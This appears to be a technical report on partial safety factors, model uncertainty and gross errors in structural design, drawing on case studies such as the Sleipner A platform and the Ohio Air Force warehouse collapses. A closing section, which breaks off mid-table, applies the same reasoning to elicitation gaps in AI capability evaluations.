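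The upper end of these ranges is well above the 0.12 to 0.18 of the Turin studies, which suggests that ratios calculated after the test understate the error. Other differences could also contribute to the gap. A contest includes many analysts with different levels of experience, while a single research group ran all the Turin simulations, so the nine or eighteen combinations reflect differences between programs and material laws but little of the variation between analysts. Organisers may also choose specimens that are unusually hard to predict. To separate the effect of hindsight from these other causes, the same analysts would have to simulate the same specimens before and after seeing the results.

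Contests can also understate the error. Most of the contests that Schlune and colleagues reviewed used simple specimens whose strength depends on one critical section. The strength of a continuous structure also depends on how far each section can deform before it fails, which is harder to simulate.

### Validating one's own choices

An engineer who needs a γRd can take a published average or simulate a set of relevant tests and calculate a factor from the ratios. The Turin data show how much the two can differ. The next table applies the usual formula, with the error as accompanying, to the best and worst single combinations:

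| Study | Published γRd | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane members | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Cyclic loading | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.50 |

An engineer who simulated a wall under cyclic loading with the worst combination and applied the published 1.33 would overestimate the design resistance that the tests justify by about 13%. With the best combination, the engineer would underestimate it by about 16%. The differences between combinations are too large to be due to chance. In the cyclic study, the mean ratio is 0.97 for the best combination and 0.77 for the worst, and the uncertainty of each mean, with 17 walls, is about 0.02.

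An engineer who uses a published average also assumes that their own simulations are as careful as the researchers' were. Gino and colleagues state that they ran all their simulations after a sensitivity and calibration analysis, and that designers should be familiar with this approach. An engineer who skips the calibration has no good reason to expect the published scatter, so validation is still necessary.

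Validating one combination on the 17 walls would take 17 simulations, instead of the 306 in the Turin studies. The engineer chooses tests with the type of failure expected in the structure, and uses some of them to settle the mesh, the material laws and the stopping rule. The remaining tests then show how well those settings predict results that were not used to choose them. Changing the settings after seeing these results would reintroduce hindsight. The same engineer, or at least the same office, should do the validation and the design, so that the ratios include the effect of the analyst's habits.

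The main objection is that there may be too few suitable tests to establish the scatter. Published statistics can then serve as the prior in the Bayesian estimate described earlier. For example, if an engineer gives the cyclic study's typical ratio of 0.88 the weight of three tests and obtains an average of 0.97 from six walls, the combined ratio is 0.94.

If no laboratory has tested a similar structure, the published factor may be all the engineer has. Running the design with a second program and another reasonable tension law at least shows whether the calculated strength depends heavily on those choices. Close agreement does not prove the answer is right, since all 18 predictions for the wall above were too high.

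A γRd of 1.0 is hard to justify even after validation. The best combination in either study needed 1.04 despite a favourable bias of 1.07.

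## Error in the calculated loads and forces

Errors enter the calculated load effect when the engineer converts wind, snow or traffic into forces on the structure, and again when they calculate how those forces spread through its beams and columns. For both errors, a mean θ above 1 is unsafe, because the real force is then larger on average than the calculated one.

### From weather and traffic to forces

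To find the wind force on a building, the Eurocode multiplies the wind pressure 10 m above open ground by an exposure coefficient for terrain and height, a force coefficient for the building's shape, and a structural factor. The structural factor allows for vibration and for gusts that do not strike the whole surface at once. All four numbers are estimates, like the shape coefficient for snow described earlier. For a road bridge, the Eurocode replaces the real vehicles with a uniform load on each lane plus the axles of a heavy truck.

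An error in the wind pressure changes all the wind forces in a building by the same proportion, whereas an error in the structural analysis usually raises some forces and lowers others.

### One span and two spans

A concrete beam that spans 8 m between simple supports and carries 16 kN per metre, like the steel beam at the start, has a midspan moment of 128 kN·m. Equilibrium alone fixes this value, so it does not depend on the beam's stiffness or on whether the beam has cracked. Engineers call such a structure statically determinate.

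Now suppose the beam continues over a middle support into a second, identical span. Equilibrium requires only that the midspan moment plus half the moment over the middle support equals 128 kN·m, and many pairs of values satisfy this. The stiffness of each part of the beam determines which pair occurs, so the structure is statically indeterminate:

| Beam | Moment over middle support | Largest moment in span |
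|---|---|---|
| Two separate spans | 0 | 128 kN·m |
| Continuous, same stiffness throughout | 128 kN·m | 72 kN·m |
| Continuous, cracks halve the stiffness within 2 m of the middle support | 102 kN·m | 82 kN·m |

Engineers usually assume uncracked concrete, because its stiffness does not depend on the load or the reinforcement. If the third row describes the real beam, θ is 1.14 in the span and 0.80 over the support.

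The error may not lower the load at which the beam fails, because the steel over the support can yield and pass further load to the span (Malja, 2024, *Influence of model uncertainty and long term deformations in action effects calculation*). But if the section over the support breaks before the span reaches its full strength, the beam fails at a lower load than the engineer calculated.

### Recommended values

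JCSS recommends modelling the error in calculated internal forces with a lognormal θ that has a mean of 1.0 and a coefficient of variation of 0.05 to 0.20, depending on the type of force. The calibrations described earlier used values within this range, 0.05 for steel members and 0.10 for shear in slabs. According to JCSS, the scatter also depends on the type of structure, such as a frame, plate or shell, and errors at different points of one structure are partly correlated.

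These values rest largely on judgement. JCSS says it had "a more or less standard" finite element analysis in mind. Malja points out that JCSS does not specify how the material behaves in that analysis, and he assumes that it is linear and uncracked.

Tests are scarce partly because laboratories usually measure strength by placing a beam on two supports, so that equilibrium gives the exact force in the specimen. This works well for checking a resistance formula, but it eliminates the error in the structural analysis. To measure that error, a laboratory has to build a larger, statically indeterminate specimen and measure its reactions as well as the load. Malja found too few such tests for a statistical analysis.

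The 2002 edition of EN 1990 recommends a γSd between 1.05 and 1.15 for designers who apply it separately. Malja traces the range to a 1959 document of the European concrete committee, which proposed 1.15 for "moderately careful or uncertain studies and calculations" and did not mention statically indeterminate structures. The 2022 final draft of the new edition gives no general value.

The method used earlier for γRd also converts the recommended scatter into a γSd, which is approximately exp(αβVθ) for a mean of 1.0. The table uses a β of 3.8 and an α of 0.7 for a dominant error or 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for an accompanying one:

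| Scatter, Vθ | γSd, accompanying | γSd, dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| 0.20 | 1.24 | 1.70 |

Factors of 1.05 to 1.15 therefore cover an accompanying error with a scatter of up to about 0.13, but they are too low for the upper end of the JCSS range.

### The share of γSd in 1.35

The earlier illustration split the factor of 1.35 on permanent load into a γSd of 1.05 and a γf of 1.29. Load statistics give a similar split. For a normally distributed load with a mean equal to its characteristic value and a V of 0.10, γf is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10 = 1.27. Multiplying by a γSd of 1.05 gives 1.33, close to 1.35. If γSd were 1.15 and the total stayed at 1.35, γf would be only 1.17, which is enough for a V of about 0.065.

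The single V of 0.10 covers two kinds of permanent load that vary by very different amounts. In the concrete building that Malja studied, V was 0.04 to 0.05 for the weight of the structure and about 0.14 for floor finishes, ceilings and partition walls. The same calculation, with a γSd of 1.05, gives a total factor of about 1.18 for the structure and 1.43 for the rest. These figures are rough, because they treat each load as dominant, but they suggest that 1.35 is too high for the structure and too low for the rest. Aurelio Muttoni, who supervised the thesis, writes in its foreword that engineers had long suspected this and that Malja's reliability analysis of road bridges confirms it. Malja proposes separate factors for the two kinds of load.

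### Malja's crossed beams

Because tests were scarce, Malja combined existing ones. He collected complete load and deflection records for 93 concrete beams that laboratories had loaded at midspan until they failed, 46 in bending and 47 in shear. He then imagined two of the beams joined at midspan, where they cross under a single load. The joined beams deflect equally, so the load on the pair at any deflection is the sum of the two loads recorded at that deflection. The 93 beams form 4,278 pairs.

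For each pair, Malja calculated how the load divides between the beams and compared this with the test records. For example, if the calculated load is 100 kN on each beam and the recorded loads are 107 kN and 93 kN, the values of θ are 1.07 and 0.93. Overestimating the force in one beam generally means underestimating it in the other, so the mean of θ was always close to 1. Malja set the calculated strength of each beam equal to its tested strength so that errors in the resistance formula could not affect the comparison.

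He also checked that crossed beams behave like a continuous one. He used the measured stiffness of four of the test beams to compare crossed pairs with a beam clamped at both ends. The forces shifted in nearly the same way, except where one section was extremely weak.

The scatter depends on how evenly the engineer matches strength to the calculated forces. With the usual uncracked stiffness, V was 0.065 when neither beam was more than 10% stronger than the calculation required. It rose when one beam had more spare strength, because the beams then crack by different amounts. Minimum reinforcement rules and standard bar sizes often give real beams spare strength, so 0.065 is probably near the low end of what occurs in practice. Assuming every section is fully cracked gave a much larger scatter, since a beam may still be largely uncracked when the pair fails. Calculations that follow cracking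 as the load grows were more accurate and hardly affected by spare strength.

Calculating the forces more accurately added little safety. Malja also compared the total load each pair carried with the calculated total, as a ratio of carried to calculated load. The simple uncracked calculation had more scatter than the refined ones, but it also underestimated the total by more on average. As a result, for all the methods that ignore yielding or follow cracking, 5% of pairs fell below a ratio of 0.95 to 0.98. The type of failure mattered more, with 5% of ductile pairs falling below about 1.00 and 5% of brittle pairs below about 0.90. Calculations that allowed unlimited yielding could be badly unsafe unless the beams met the Eurocode's ductility requirements.

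Malja then used the scatter of 0.065 in reliability calculations for a concrete frame with 8 m spans and several uses, from housing to shops. He concluded that a γSd of 1.05 to 1.15 is reasonable, which is the same range as before but now based on measurements. Bending needs a higher γSd than shear because shear strength varies more (V is about 0.22 for shear and 0.08 for bending) and accounts for more of the total uncertainty. Putting γSd on the load side makes it difficult to allow for the type of failure, which depends on the resistance.

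All 4,278 pairs come from the same 93 beams, so they are far from independent. The range doesn't cover the choices engineers make when they model a complicated building in software. It also leaves out changes during construction, when a structure carries part of its weight before it is complete and creep later redistributes the forces. For structures that change substantially during construction, such as high-rise buildings, Malja recommends a sensitivity analysis.

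### Hidden safety in the wind load

Load calculations can be much less accurate than the structural analysis, and their bias can act as a safety margin not stated in the code. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, calls this margin hidden safety. He measures it by its effect on the probability of failure, because the same bias can matter a great deal in a light steel roof but very little in a heavy concrete building.

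Teichgräber compared the Eurocode's four wind values with estimates of their real values at individual sites. He then replaced the code values with better ones, which he assumed would come from long-term wind measurements on site and wind tunnel tests. The next table shows the results if the designer keeps the existing partial factors. The scatter is that of the ratio of real to code value, and the combined bias and scatter assume that the four errors are independent.

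| Number replaced | Real ÷ code value, mean | Scatter | Average required strength | Probability of failure | Extra factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.8 | 0.30 | × 0.80 | × 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.8 | 0.15 | × 0.84 | × 3.05 | 1.19 |
| Force coefficient | 0.9 | 0.20 | × 0.92 | × 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Structural factor | 1.0 | 0.15 | × 1.00 | × 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.58 | 0.43 | × 0.62 | × 4.22 | 1.20 |

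On average, the real wind load is a little under 60% of the code's value. But the scatter is so large that the real load exceeds the code's value for about 1 building in 16.

A better calculation makes structures less safe by removing the bias, and safer by reducing the scatter. For the wind pressure, the two effects nearly cancel, because site measurements reduce the scatter from 0.30 to 0.10. The exposure coefficient has the same bias but much less scatter to remove, so correcting the coefficient triples the probability of failure.

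The usual wind factor of 1.5 therefore provides the intended safety only if the load calculation overestimates on average. If a designer uses the same factor with more accurate wind tunnel results, the structure is more than four times as likely to fail. To restore the original reliability, Teichgräber multiplies the wind factor by 1.20, which would raise 1.5 to 1.8. The average required strength is then still 30% lower than under the code, because wind tunnel results match the strength more closely to what each building needs.

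The value of 1.20 is less certain than the argument for it. Records from 265 German weather stations support the bias in the wind pressure, with a mean ratio of 0.82 and a scatter of 0.36. But Teichgräber found no data to check the exposure coefficient, which alone requires an extra factor of 1.19, so he relied on published suggestions. His calculations also cover only structures whose variable load is wind.

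### New and existing bridges

Teichgräber found a similar margin in the Eurocode traffic load. He simulated 100 years of traffic on 27 concrete motorway bridges, based on measurements from German roads. The simulated characteristic forces averaged 70% to 79% of the Eurocode's, and designing for them would save 29% of the reinforcement. But in a simplified reliability calculation, designing new bridges this way raised the average probability of failure about sixfold, so the simulation would also need an extra factor.

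The extra factor may be unnecessary for reassessing existing bridges, provided that the simulation is clearly more accurate than the code's load. Teichgräber supposed that traffic loads had grown by 30% since construction and accepted a bridge if its original design load was at least as high as the new simulated one. On this test, 69% of the bridges passed, and their average probability of failure was about a third of the original level. Most of them were stronger than the simulation requires, whereas a new bridge designed from the simulation has only the required strength. When Teichgräber assumed that the simulation had nearly as much scatter as the code's load, the accepted bridges no longer met the original level of safety.

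## Judging a factor: extrapolation, double counting and mistakes it does not cover

A reviewer of a proposed partial factor usually gets one number and a short justification. The reviewer can check the arithmetic in a few minutes, but a correctly calculated factor can still be wrong for the structure in question. The questions below start with the tests behind the factor and end with mistakes that no test would reveal.

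### Do the tests cover the structure?

Nadolski and Sykora point out that the bias and scatter apply only within the range of the test data. The reviewer therefore needs the smallest and largest tested value of every input. It is a bad sign if the structure lies outside any of these ranges, and worse if the proposal doesn't give them. For shear in concrete without stirrups, depth is the first input to check.

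In the 1950s the US Air Force built warehouses to a common design at many bases. A case study by UNC Charlotte describes the one at Wilkins Air Force Depot in Shelby, Ohio, a 122 m wide building with concrete frames of six 20 m spans. The designers relied on the concrete alone to carry the shear. On 17 August 1955, about 370 m² of the roof collapsed under its own weight alone. Severe cracks had appeared two weeks earlier, and temporary props were already in place. The design, materials and workmanship met the standards of the day.

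The case study attributes the failure to combined shear and tension, as the engineer Jacob Feld did. Concrete shrinks as it dries and shortens as it cools. The roof's expansion joints, steel plates meant to slide over each other, had locked, so the girders could not shorten freely and went into tension. The Portland Cement Association then tested beams with and without tension, and those in tension failed in the same way as the warehouse frames.

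Later researchers also pointed to the size of the girders. The American code of the time ignored the size effect, allowing the same shear stress (the shear force divided by the width and effective depth) in a beam of any depth. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because warehouses with the same girders survived where the joints worked, but it may explain why the girders had so little margin against the tension. Soon after the collapse, Anderson (1957) wrote in *Rigid Frame Failures* that the way concrete members transfer shear was "not fully understood".

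The two generations of Eurocode formula give an idea of how large the size effect is. The table shows the calculated shear stress at failure as a percentage of that in a beam with an effective depth of 250 mm, for the same concrete and the same percentage of reinforcement:

| Effective depth | First-generation formula | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 250 mm | 100% | 100% |
| 500 mm | 86% | 79% |
| 800 mm | 79% | 68% |
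| 1,500 mm | 72% | 55% |
| 3,000 mm | 66% | 44% |

A formula that ignored depth and was based on tests of 250 mm beams would overestimate the strength of an 800 mm girder by 26% according to the first column of results and by 47% according to the second. The two formulas differ by only 9% at 500 mm but by about 50% at 3 m, so tests on small specimens are a poor guide to which is right for a large member.

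Measured ratios support a steeper fall with depth than the first-generation formula allows. Sýkora and colleagues cite two research groups, one at the University of Stellenbosch, that found the formula's test-to-prediction ratio decreasing with depth. The groups disagreed about whether the ratio also depends on the amount of bending steel.

When a structure lies outside the tested range, the reviewer can ask for a factor that extends the trend and includes its uncertainty. Suppose the tests centre on a depth of 300 mm, with a typical ratio of 1.10 and a scatter of 0.15. The ratio is proportional to depth to the power of −0.15, and the standard error of that exponent is 0.05. For a beam 1.5 m deep, the typical ratio drops to 0.86. The uncertain exponent adds a scatter of 0.05 × ln 5 = 0.08, which combines with the original 0.15 to give 0.17. If the formula's error dominates, γRd rises from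 1.43 to 1.94.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues beyond the tests, which only tests on deeper beams can confirm. If a large test is too expensive, the code committee can limit the formula to the tested depths, or the designer can add stirrups so that the strength no longer depends on the concrete alone. A small amount of stirrups may not be enough. Part of the roof of a second warehouse, at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia, collapsed in September 1956, although its revised design had extra top bars and a stirrup content of about 0.06%.

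The type of loading is also part of the tested range. Ordinary shear tests put no tension along the beam, so a factor based on them would not have covered the Ohio girders even if the specimens had been just as deep.

### Does another margin already cover the error?

Suppose a reviewer receives a proposal to add a γRd of 1.3 to the first-generation shear formula for slabs. The value has a respectable origin, since Sýkora and colleagues obtain about 1.3 for this formula by treating its error as accompanying. But the formula already contains three margins. The next table shows how much each one adds to the ratio of average strength to design resistance:

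| Margin | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of 0.18 instead of about 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Characteristic instead of average concrete strength | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Partial factor | 1.50 | 1.86 |
| Proposed γRd | 1.30 | 2.42 |

The reviewer can compare the total with what the scatter requires. For a slab with an effective depth of 300 mm, the formula contributes a scatter of 0.238, the concrete 0.05 and the depth about 0.03, which combine to 0.245. With the usual αβ of 3.04, the average strength has to be about 2.15 times the design resistance. The existing margins fall short of this, but an extra factor of about 1.15 would be enough, which is close to the 20% increase that Slobbe and colleagues obtained from a full calibration. The proposed factor of 1.3 is about 13% higher than needed because it includes some of the margin twice.

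A common sign of double counting is a bias of 1.0 that nobody measured. For buckling of steel columns, a scatter of 0.10 gives a dominant γRd of 1.36 with a bias of 1.0, but 1.18 with the recommended bias of 1.15. The Eurocode buckling curves are deliberately low, so a designer who uses 1.36 counts that margin twice.

Errors in dimensions are also easy to count twice. Sýkora and colleagues describe a proposal by a fib working group that splits γRd into two factors. The factor for the calculation model is 1.05 where concrete governs and 1.025 where reinforcement does. The factor for the size of the section and the position of the bars is 1.05. If a designer uses both factors and also subtracts 10 mm from an effective depth of 150 mm, the design allows for misplaced bars twice, once in the 5% for dimensions and again in the depth reduction of about 7%. For an existing structure whose measured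 dimensions vary little, the factor for dimensions can be 1.0.

Sýkora and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb from Taerwe (1993) that the error of a calculation model should be calibrated separately if its scatter is 0.2 or more, and that a conservative formula with less scatter may need no extra factor. By this rule, shear in slabs needs separate calibration, while ordinary bending may not.

The remedy for double counting is to recalculate the total, because deleting a margin that looks redundant can leave the design unsafe. In the wind load example described earlier, removing a hidden margin made the existing partial factor too small.

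### Do the errors of different members cancel?

A floor with ten beams can be safer than one beam, because a beam weaker than predicted can share its load with stronger ones, but only as far as the errors are independent. If the formula overestimates the strength of a certain type of beam by 10%, it does so for all ten.

JCSS assumes partial correlation. It considers full correlation unlikely because circumstances usually differ from one point of a structure to another.

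For n equal, ductile members that share a load, the scatter of their total strength due to the formula is

Vtotal = Vθ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two members. With a Vθ of 0.15 and an unbiased formula, the results are:

| Correlation, ρ | Vtotal, 10 members | Dominant γRd, 10 members | Vtotal, 100 members | Dominant γRd, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
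| 0 | 0.047 | 1.15 | 0.015 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 1.40 | 0.107 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 1.58 | 0.150 | 1.58 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ninety more members hardly reduce the factor, because half of the variance is common to all of them. Assuming independent errors could therefore give a factor of 1.05 where 1.38 is needed.

The effect reverses if the structure collapses as soon as one member fails, so independence becomes the cautious assumption. For ten members with independent errors, the chance that at least one θ falls below its design value is about 1 in 85, compared with 1 in 850 for a single member or for ten members with fully correlated errors.

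A reviewer should check whether a system calculation draws a new θ for every member, which assumes no correlation between members, or applies one θ to the whole structure, which assumes full correlation. Running both versions takes little extra work, and the less favourable result is a safe choice when the true correlation is unknown.

A wrong bias does the most damage across many structures, because the error does not average out when they all use the same formula. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a β of 3.8 over 50 years, with a combined scatter of 0.20 in resistance and loads. The expected number of failures is about 0.07. If the true bias of the formula is 0.90 instead of 1.00, β falls to about 3.3 and the expected number rises to about 0.5. After the two Air Force warehouse collapses, construction of that type stopped until a new design was ready, and engineers strengthened the existing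 frames with tensioned steel straps.

### Could someone have made a mistake?

Sleipner A was a gas and oil platform for the North Sea. Its 110 m high concrete base consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards to support the deck. Where the walls between cells met, they enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with water once the cells were submerged, so their walls had to resist high pressure.

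On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base of the Sleipner platform into the Gandsfjord near Stavanger, Norway, to prepare it for the deck. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) report in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that a tricell wall failed under the pressure of about 65 m of water, when the base was about 5 m short of its planned depth. The pumps could not keep up, and the base imploded as it sank. The 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The total loss was about $700 million.

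Two of the errors were in the calculations. According to SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that advised the investigation, a linear finite element analysis of the whole base underestimated the shear in the tricell walls by 47%, so the real shear was 1.89 times the calculated value. The strength formula, from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, overestimated how much compression along the wall increases its shear strength. The formula predicted failure at a head of 120 m, so the test-to-prediction ratio was 65/120 = 0.54.

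The underestimated shear was a gross error, because a careful engineer using the same method would have obtained a much more accurate value. The error in the strength formula was model uncertainty, because anyone using the formula would have obtained the same result. The question about the tested range applies to the formula.

The reinforcement detailing weakened the wall further. The stirrups stopped just below where the wall failed, and the bars across the corner of the tricell were too short. Collins and colleagues calculated that extending the stirrups upwards, or lengthening those bars by about half a metre, would have raised the head the wall could resist by about 20 m. That would have been enough for the 70 m it had to carry, but not for the 105 m that a safety factor of 1.5 required.

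No factor derived from ordinary scatter would have covered the error in the calculated shear. With the coefficient of variation of 0.10 that calibrators often assume for calculated forces, a real force 1.89 times the calculated one is more than six standard deviations from the mean and would occur less than once in ten billion calculations. The analysis was faulty, and the published scatter comes from analyses that people believed to be correct. An analyst who simulates a laboratory test and gets a ratio of 0.5 looks for the mistake and corrects it before publishing.

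JCSS's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* states that the numbers in its model code leave out gross errors, and calls this one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from actual failure frequencies. The simulation statistics that Sýkora and colleagues reproduce from prediction contests also exclude gross errors.

Designers rely on checking to catch gross errors, but the checks on Sleipner A depended on the analysis they were supposed to test. The design software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases to identify the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. Because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high, the software did not flag the ends of the tricell walls. The formal quality assurance procedures also missed the errors. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure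 Loss* (1991) reports that the owner, Statoil, found few independent evaluations of the global analysis.

A short calculation would have shown that the shear was wrong. Seawater 70 m deep exerts a pressure of about 700 kN/m². If a wall spans 4 m between its corners, each metre of its height carries 2,800 kN, and by symmetry each end takes 1,400 kN. This follows from equilibrium and does not depend on the mesh or the stiffness of the wall. A computer result of about 740 kN, 47% lower, could not be right. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, notes that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections are.

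A check of the forces alone would not have saved the platform. With the correct shear, the code formula still predicted failure at 120 m, 1.7 times the required 70 m, so the wall would have passed. Statoil also concluded that correct forces alone would not have ensured a correct design. An independent check therefore has to cover the strength as well, preferably with a different calculation model. After the accident, a nonlinear analysis at the University of Toronto predicted failure at 62 m.

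The engineers designed the replacement using the hand methods applied to the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier. They had finished the whole design, and most of the structure was standing, before the new computer results were available. The base received its deck in April 1993. Ivar (1997), in a SINTEF paper on the lessons of the accident, recommends more teaching of basic structural mechanics, better coordination between the preliminary design and the finite element analysis, and automatic warnings in commercial software.

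### Would a larger factor help anyway?

A larger factor does protect against some mistakes. The next table shows the chance of failure over 50 years for a structure designed to a β of 3.8, if the resistance and loads together have a lognormal scatter of 0.20:

| Mistake in the design | Existing factor | Factor 20% larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Margin overestimated 1.2 times | 1 in 500 | 1 in 14,000 |
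| Margin overestimated 1.89 times, like the Sleipner shear | 27% | 6% |
| Margin overestimated 3.5 times, like the Sleipner shear and strength together | 99% | 94% |

The larger factor fully compensates for a 20% mistake and greatly reduces the danger from a 1.89-fold mistake, but it gives almost no protection against the combination of mistakes that sank Sleipner A.

Whether checking does better than the larger factor depends on the size of the mistakes. Suppose one design in 1,000 contains a mistake that makes the calculation wrong by 1.89 times. Mistakes then cause about four fifths of failures, and the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 2,900. The larger factor reduces it to about 1 in 16,000, and checks that find nine mistakes out of ten reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. If the calculation is wrong by 3.5 times instead, the chance of failure is about 1 in 1,100 with the larger factor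 and about 1 in 5,800 with the checks. These frequencies are invented, and reliable data on how often designs contain serious mistakes would change the comparison.

The larger factor also adds material to every structure, including those without mistakes. For floating structures, using it may not be possible. Collins and colleagues explain that if the walls of such a platform are too thick, it will not float, or will not be stable while ships tow it to the field.

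A factor also cannot allow for a force that the analysis left out, because it only multiplies the calculated force. The designers of the Ohio warehouse had calculated no tension in the girders, so even a factor of 10 would have left the calculated tension at zero. Minimum reinforcement does provide some strength against such forces, and Collins and colleagues advise designers to be generous with stirrups, even in walls. Adding steel in places that would otherwise fail suddenly is a better use of money than a general increase in the factors, provided that someone has also checked the design independently.

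### Checklist for a proposed factor

| What to ask for | Sign that something is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The exact formula and definition of failure | The statistics come from another code or edition | Recalculate the ratios with the formula in use |
| The list of tests, including the excluded ones | Low ratios are missing without an explanation | Restore them or find the cause |
| The tested range of every input | The structure lies outside it | Extend the trend with its uncertainty, test larger specimens or limit the scope |
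| The loading and supports in the tests | The structure can develop forces that no specimen had | Test that condition, or provide reinforcement for it |
| The source of the bias | The proposal assumes 1.0 | Use the measured value |
| The ratio of average strength to design resistance | It is well above or below what the combined scatter requires | Recalculate the whole margin before changing one part |
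| The value of α for the formula's error | It is 0.32, although this error is the largest | Use 0.8, or a joint factor |
| The treatment of θ in a system calculation | Every member has an independent error | Repeat with full correlation and use the worse result |
| A hand calculation of the main forces | Software chose the sections to check | Let an independent engineer choose them |
| A second calculation of forces and strength | It uses the same mesh or the same strength formula | Repeat it with a different calculation model |

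## Allowing for AI capability that a test does not bring out

An evaluation of an AI system, like a strength calculation, produces a figure that can differ from the real value. The evaluator gives the system tasks, such as repairing a faulty web server or finding a weakness in a computer network, and records how many it completes. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the system needs before release. If the system can do more than it did in the test, those safeguards may be too weak.

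### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means bringing out what a system can do. Evaluators can write better instructions, or prompts, include worked examples, and give the system tools such as a web browser or the ability to run code. They can also improve the scaffolding, the program that passes the system the result of each action and prompts it for the next one. Finally, they can fine-tune the system, which means training it further on examples of the task.

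All of these can raise the score of a system that has already finished its main training. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do, provided that its successes are genuine. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability an evaluation measures and the capability that better prompting, tools or training would show. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the evaluator Apollo Research observed that systems which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

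METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems, aims for a score that represents what a system could do after plausible later improvements, partly because people who misuse a system may fine-tune or prompt it themselves.

### The nearest equivalent of a test-to-prediction ratio

For the same system and the same tasks, an evaluator can calculate

elicitation ratio = score with stronger elicitation / score in the first evaluation

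The first score corresponds to the predicted strength and the second to the tested strength. A ratio of 1.5 means that the system scored 50% higher when someone tried harder to bring out its capability.

A high ratio is unfavourable here, unlike in a beam test, because safety depends on a dangerous capability staying below a threshold. Capability therefore acts like a load effect, and a factor would have to multiply the score, as γSd multiplies a calculated force. With a score of 30%, a threshold of 50% and a factor of 1.5, the adjusted score would be 45% and the system would pass.

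None of the AI evaluators and developers cited in this section refers to the partial factors of structural codes, so the comparison is this report's own and not an accepted method in AI evaluation. The closest term they use is "safety margin", which METR (2024) uses for an allowance against later improvements.

### Gaps measured in 2023 and 2024

Ratios from different tasks are hard to compare, because a gain from 5% to 10% may be easier or harder than one from 50% to 100%. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put published gains in a common unit by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning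 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are based on other people's results, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own.

METR measured gaps directly on versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI system from 2023. The evaluators assembled 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions, and ran them with increasingly strong elicitation:

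| Version of GPT-4 | Success rate | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's further training, simple scaffolding | 5% | – |
| After OpenAI's further training, same scaffolding | 30% | 6.0 |
| With more tools, and the best of eight candidate actions at each step | 38% | 1.3 |

A second AI system, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among the eight actions. The last gain could be due to chance, since each of the two higher rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a system's capability dramatically after competent fine-tuning, but still expected substantial room for improvement. The evaluators could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and had no access to the system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

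The ratio of 6.0 is probably too high. The evaluators spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, and they had picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these systems. This experiment does not support the strong claim in *Frontier Lag*, which cites METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the version of the system. The gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as the gain from moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to its successor, GPT-4, and the gain from METR's own elicitation was much smaller.

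More elaborate elicitation can also lower a score. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same version of GPT-4.

### Gaps measured in 2026

In February 2026, METR (2026) checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds limited the performance of newer systems by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own systems. The comparison used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a system succeeds half the time.

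The specialised scaffolds made no significant difference. When the evaluator repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the general scaffold in 50.7% of samples for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% of samples for OpenAI's GPT-5. Quadrupling the limit on how much text Opus 4.5 could process with Claude Code barely changed the model's preliminary horizon.

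A benchmark of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 gave a very different result. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules by trying things. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports that on games kept off the public list, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software used to run a model on a benchmark) and 99.9% with another.

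The Standard harness lets a system carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the system's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. Keeping the reasoning cut the cost of the tests from about $26,000 to $19,000, so closing a large gap between what a system can do and what a test brings out need not be expensive.

### How large is Astra's gap?

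The elicitation ratio for Astra is 99.9/62.7 = 1.6, about the highest possible for a system that starts at 62.7%, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Odds, which divide the score by its distance from 100%, have no upper limit. The odds are 1.7 at 62.7% and 999 at 99.9%, a ratio of about 600.

The 600 is fragile too. It compares the best result on each harness, and Astra was using different settings for how long it reasons. The next table compares the harnesses at the same setting:

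| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
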